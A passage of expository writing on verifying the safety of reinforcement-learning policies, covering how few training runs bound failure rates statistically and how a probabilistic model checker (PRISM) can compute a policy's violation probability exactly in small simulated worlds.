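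A claim about an objective concerns the policies it usually produces, and these can differ between training runs. Passing 10,000 tests shows that one policy is safe, but more test episodes don't show how much the runs differ. If five out of five training runs give a safe policy, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 45%, at the same 95% confidence. With ten out of ten, it could be as high as 26%.

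In small simulated worlds, a researcher can avoid the first of these problems by computing a learned policy's satisfaction probability exactly. Shao and Kwiatkowska did this with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The learner trains without access to the transition probabilities, and the checker then uses them to evaluate the policy, so it can detect even a one-in-a-million violation probability without test runs. This check isn't possible for a humanoid on a real floor, because nobody has an exact model of its transition probabilities.
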